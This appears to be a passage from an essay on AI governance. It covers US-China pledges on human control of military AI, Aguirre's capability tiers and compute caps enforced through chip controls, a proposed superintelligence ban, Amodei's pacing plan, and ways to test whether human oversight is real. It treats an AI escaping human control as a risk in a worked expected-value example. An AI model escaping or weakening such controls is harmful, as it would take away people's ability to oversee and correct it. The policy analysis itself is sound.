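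In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own written account of the meeting. They signed no treaty and agreed to no inspections. Like the ban on blinding lasers, the statement requires little, since few leaders want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without them.

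Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. Both governments issued statements after the September summit in Washington. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. The agreement could help the two sides deal with an accident, but it doesn't limit what either may delegate to AI.

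Trump and Xi reached the broader understanding at their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

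Bessent's words leave the agreement's scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". An army makes thousands of small decisions for every major one, and the Patriot's two mistakes in 2003 would hardly have counted as major actions. "Involved" is also a weak word, since the officer who told the Patriot batteries to ready their launchers was involved in shooting down the F-18 without knowing that he was ordering anyone to fire.

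### Aguirre's gates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to decide in advance which kinds of AI nobody should build. In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), he uses AGI to mean autonomous general intelligence. He thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and that societies should prevent the development of such AI until they know how to control it. AI with only one or two of these properties could still do a great deal of good. A program that predicts protein structures, for example, is highly intelligent in a single field. Aguirre points out that many of the best systems for science, speech and games are narrow and take relatively little computing power to train.

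He would sort systems into tiers. Those strong in none of the three properties would face no special duties. The developer of a system strong in two would have to register it before training and make a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. A system strong in all three would need official approval even before training. Its developers would also face strict liability, meaning a victim would not have to prove carelessness, and joint and several liability, meaning the victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible.

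On top of the tiers he proposes absolute caps on computation: 10^27 operations to train a model, and 10^20 operations per second to run one. The second figure is roughly the top speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that speed, a training run would reach the first cap in

10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

Enforcement would depend on controlling chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them. Governments could require manufacturers to build in features that report a chip's location, limit how many chips can work together, or shut the chip down unless it regularly receives a coded permission. Inspectors could then check large computing centres much as satellites once checked radars. The United States already restricts China's access to chips. According to AsiaOne, it tightened those restrictions again in November 2026,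 this time including data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

The caps are the easiest part to enforce, but they don't measure agency. They would block both a very large Scientist AI and a very large agent, but a developer could stay below them and still turn a model into an agent with a few lines of code. Only the tiers and the liability depend on autonomy. The caps would also have to fall as methods improve. If the computation needed halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth after two years, and a model trained within the cap could then match one that would once have taken 8 × 10^27 operations.

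### A ban and a speed limit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, AI that could easily be modified to do so, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. A person who tried to get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

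The first part of this definition doesn't mention autonomy. An oracle that answered every question better than any human expert would be illegal even if it had no goals and could do nothing except answer. The sponsors could argue that an oracle is easy to convert into an agent, which is presumably why they mention modification. But the bill would then limit capability, and would forbid the most powerful tools along with the agents. It had not become law by December 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI would be a priority in the next Congress.

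Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to continue more slowly. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that safety work needed time to keep up with capabilities and that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a stop or a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He outlined legislation instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, explains what it would require of companies at or near the frontier:

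- They would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, and could block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- After finishing a significantly stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.
- A company could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

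None of this requires AI to remain a tool. A company could sell agents that run whole departments as long as they passed the tests. The waiting period comes closest to keeping a decision with people, because the newest model could not help design its successor until the period ended. But older models could still help during that time, and the new one could help afterwards.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calls the offer wholly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would need six more generations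 to become dangerous. Waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a real disadvantage in a market where, Parekh reports, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's own company was winning the race. The government has so far relied largely on companies' consent. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight as voluntary. Amodei is asking for laws that add to existing liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in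 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei says that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued.

| Proposal | A system that only answers questions | An agent that does office work | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Allowed below the computing caps | Allowed, with heavier duties as it becomes more general and intelligent | A proposal |
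| Sanders and Casar | Banned if it matches people at a broad range of tasks | Banned on the same condition | A bill, not law |
| Amodei | Allowed if safety keeps pace with capability | Allowed on the same condition | An outline, parts of which Anthropic follows |

### Definitions, signatures and defectors

A law against agents would have to define an agent, and researchers can't agree on a definition. A company could also split one agent into a dozen narrow services that were each harmless under the definition but together did the same work. Legislators often get around such problems by regulating something they can measure. They limit drivers' speed and alcohol, for example, instead of judging their character. For AI agents, they could limit how much money a system may spend without approval, whether it may copy itself, or how long it may run before someone reviews its work. Companies would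 game these limits too, and a limit that made sense for a program that books travel might be absurd for one that defends a network. The ban on blinding lasers avoided some of this trouble by classifying weapons by what they were designed to do. That test works less well for a general model, which its makers designed to do nearly anything.

Where the law requires a human to oversee decisions, an organisation can appoint someone who simply approves whatever the machine recommends. A regulator can detect this by planting errors, as airports do to test their security screeners. Article 14 of the Act requires effective oversight, and an authority could decide that a bank's oversight isn't effective if its loan officers approve nine out of ten planted refusals that are clearly wrong. It could then make the bank reduce the officers' workload, show them better information or stop using the score.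 This approach would be expensive, and the Act doesn't specify such a test, but it would at least make the organisation that wants to use the machine prove that its oversight works.

Rivals may defect whatever the law says. For lending, hiring and medicine this is a smaller problem than it sounds, because a foreign bank that lends in Frankfurt has to follow the same rules as a German one. It is more serious for the companies and governments that are racing to build the most powerful AI. Grace's answer is that a race is only worth winning if the winner can control what it has built. Suppose a country values being first at 100, values a joint slowdown at 20, and would lose 1,000 if its AI escaped control. If it races alone and the chance of losing control is r, it can expect

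100 × (1 − r) − 1,000 × r,

which is more than 20 only if r is below about 7%. A country that puts the risk at 10% should keep to the slowdown even if nobody is watching. One that puts it at 5% should cheat. These numbers are invented, but they explain why shared evidence about the risk could do as much to hold an agreement together as inspections.

Military decisions are harder to keep with people, because an army that lets its air defences fire a few seconds sooner gains an advantage without risking the end of the world. Chip inspections wouldn't help much, since the software that picks a target may run on a modest computer inside the launcher. To check whether an officer had really made the decision, the United States and China would have to show each other their command software and records of how their crews had used it, and neither has offered to.
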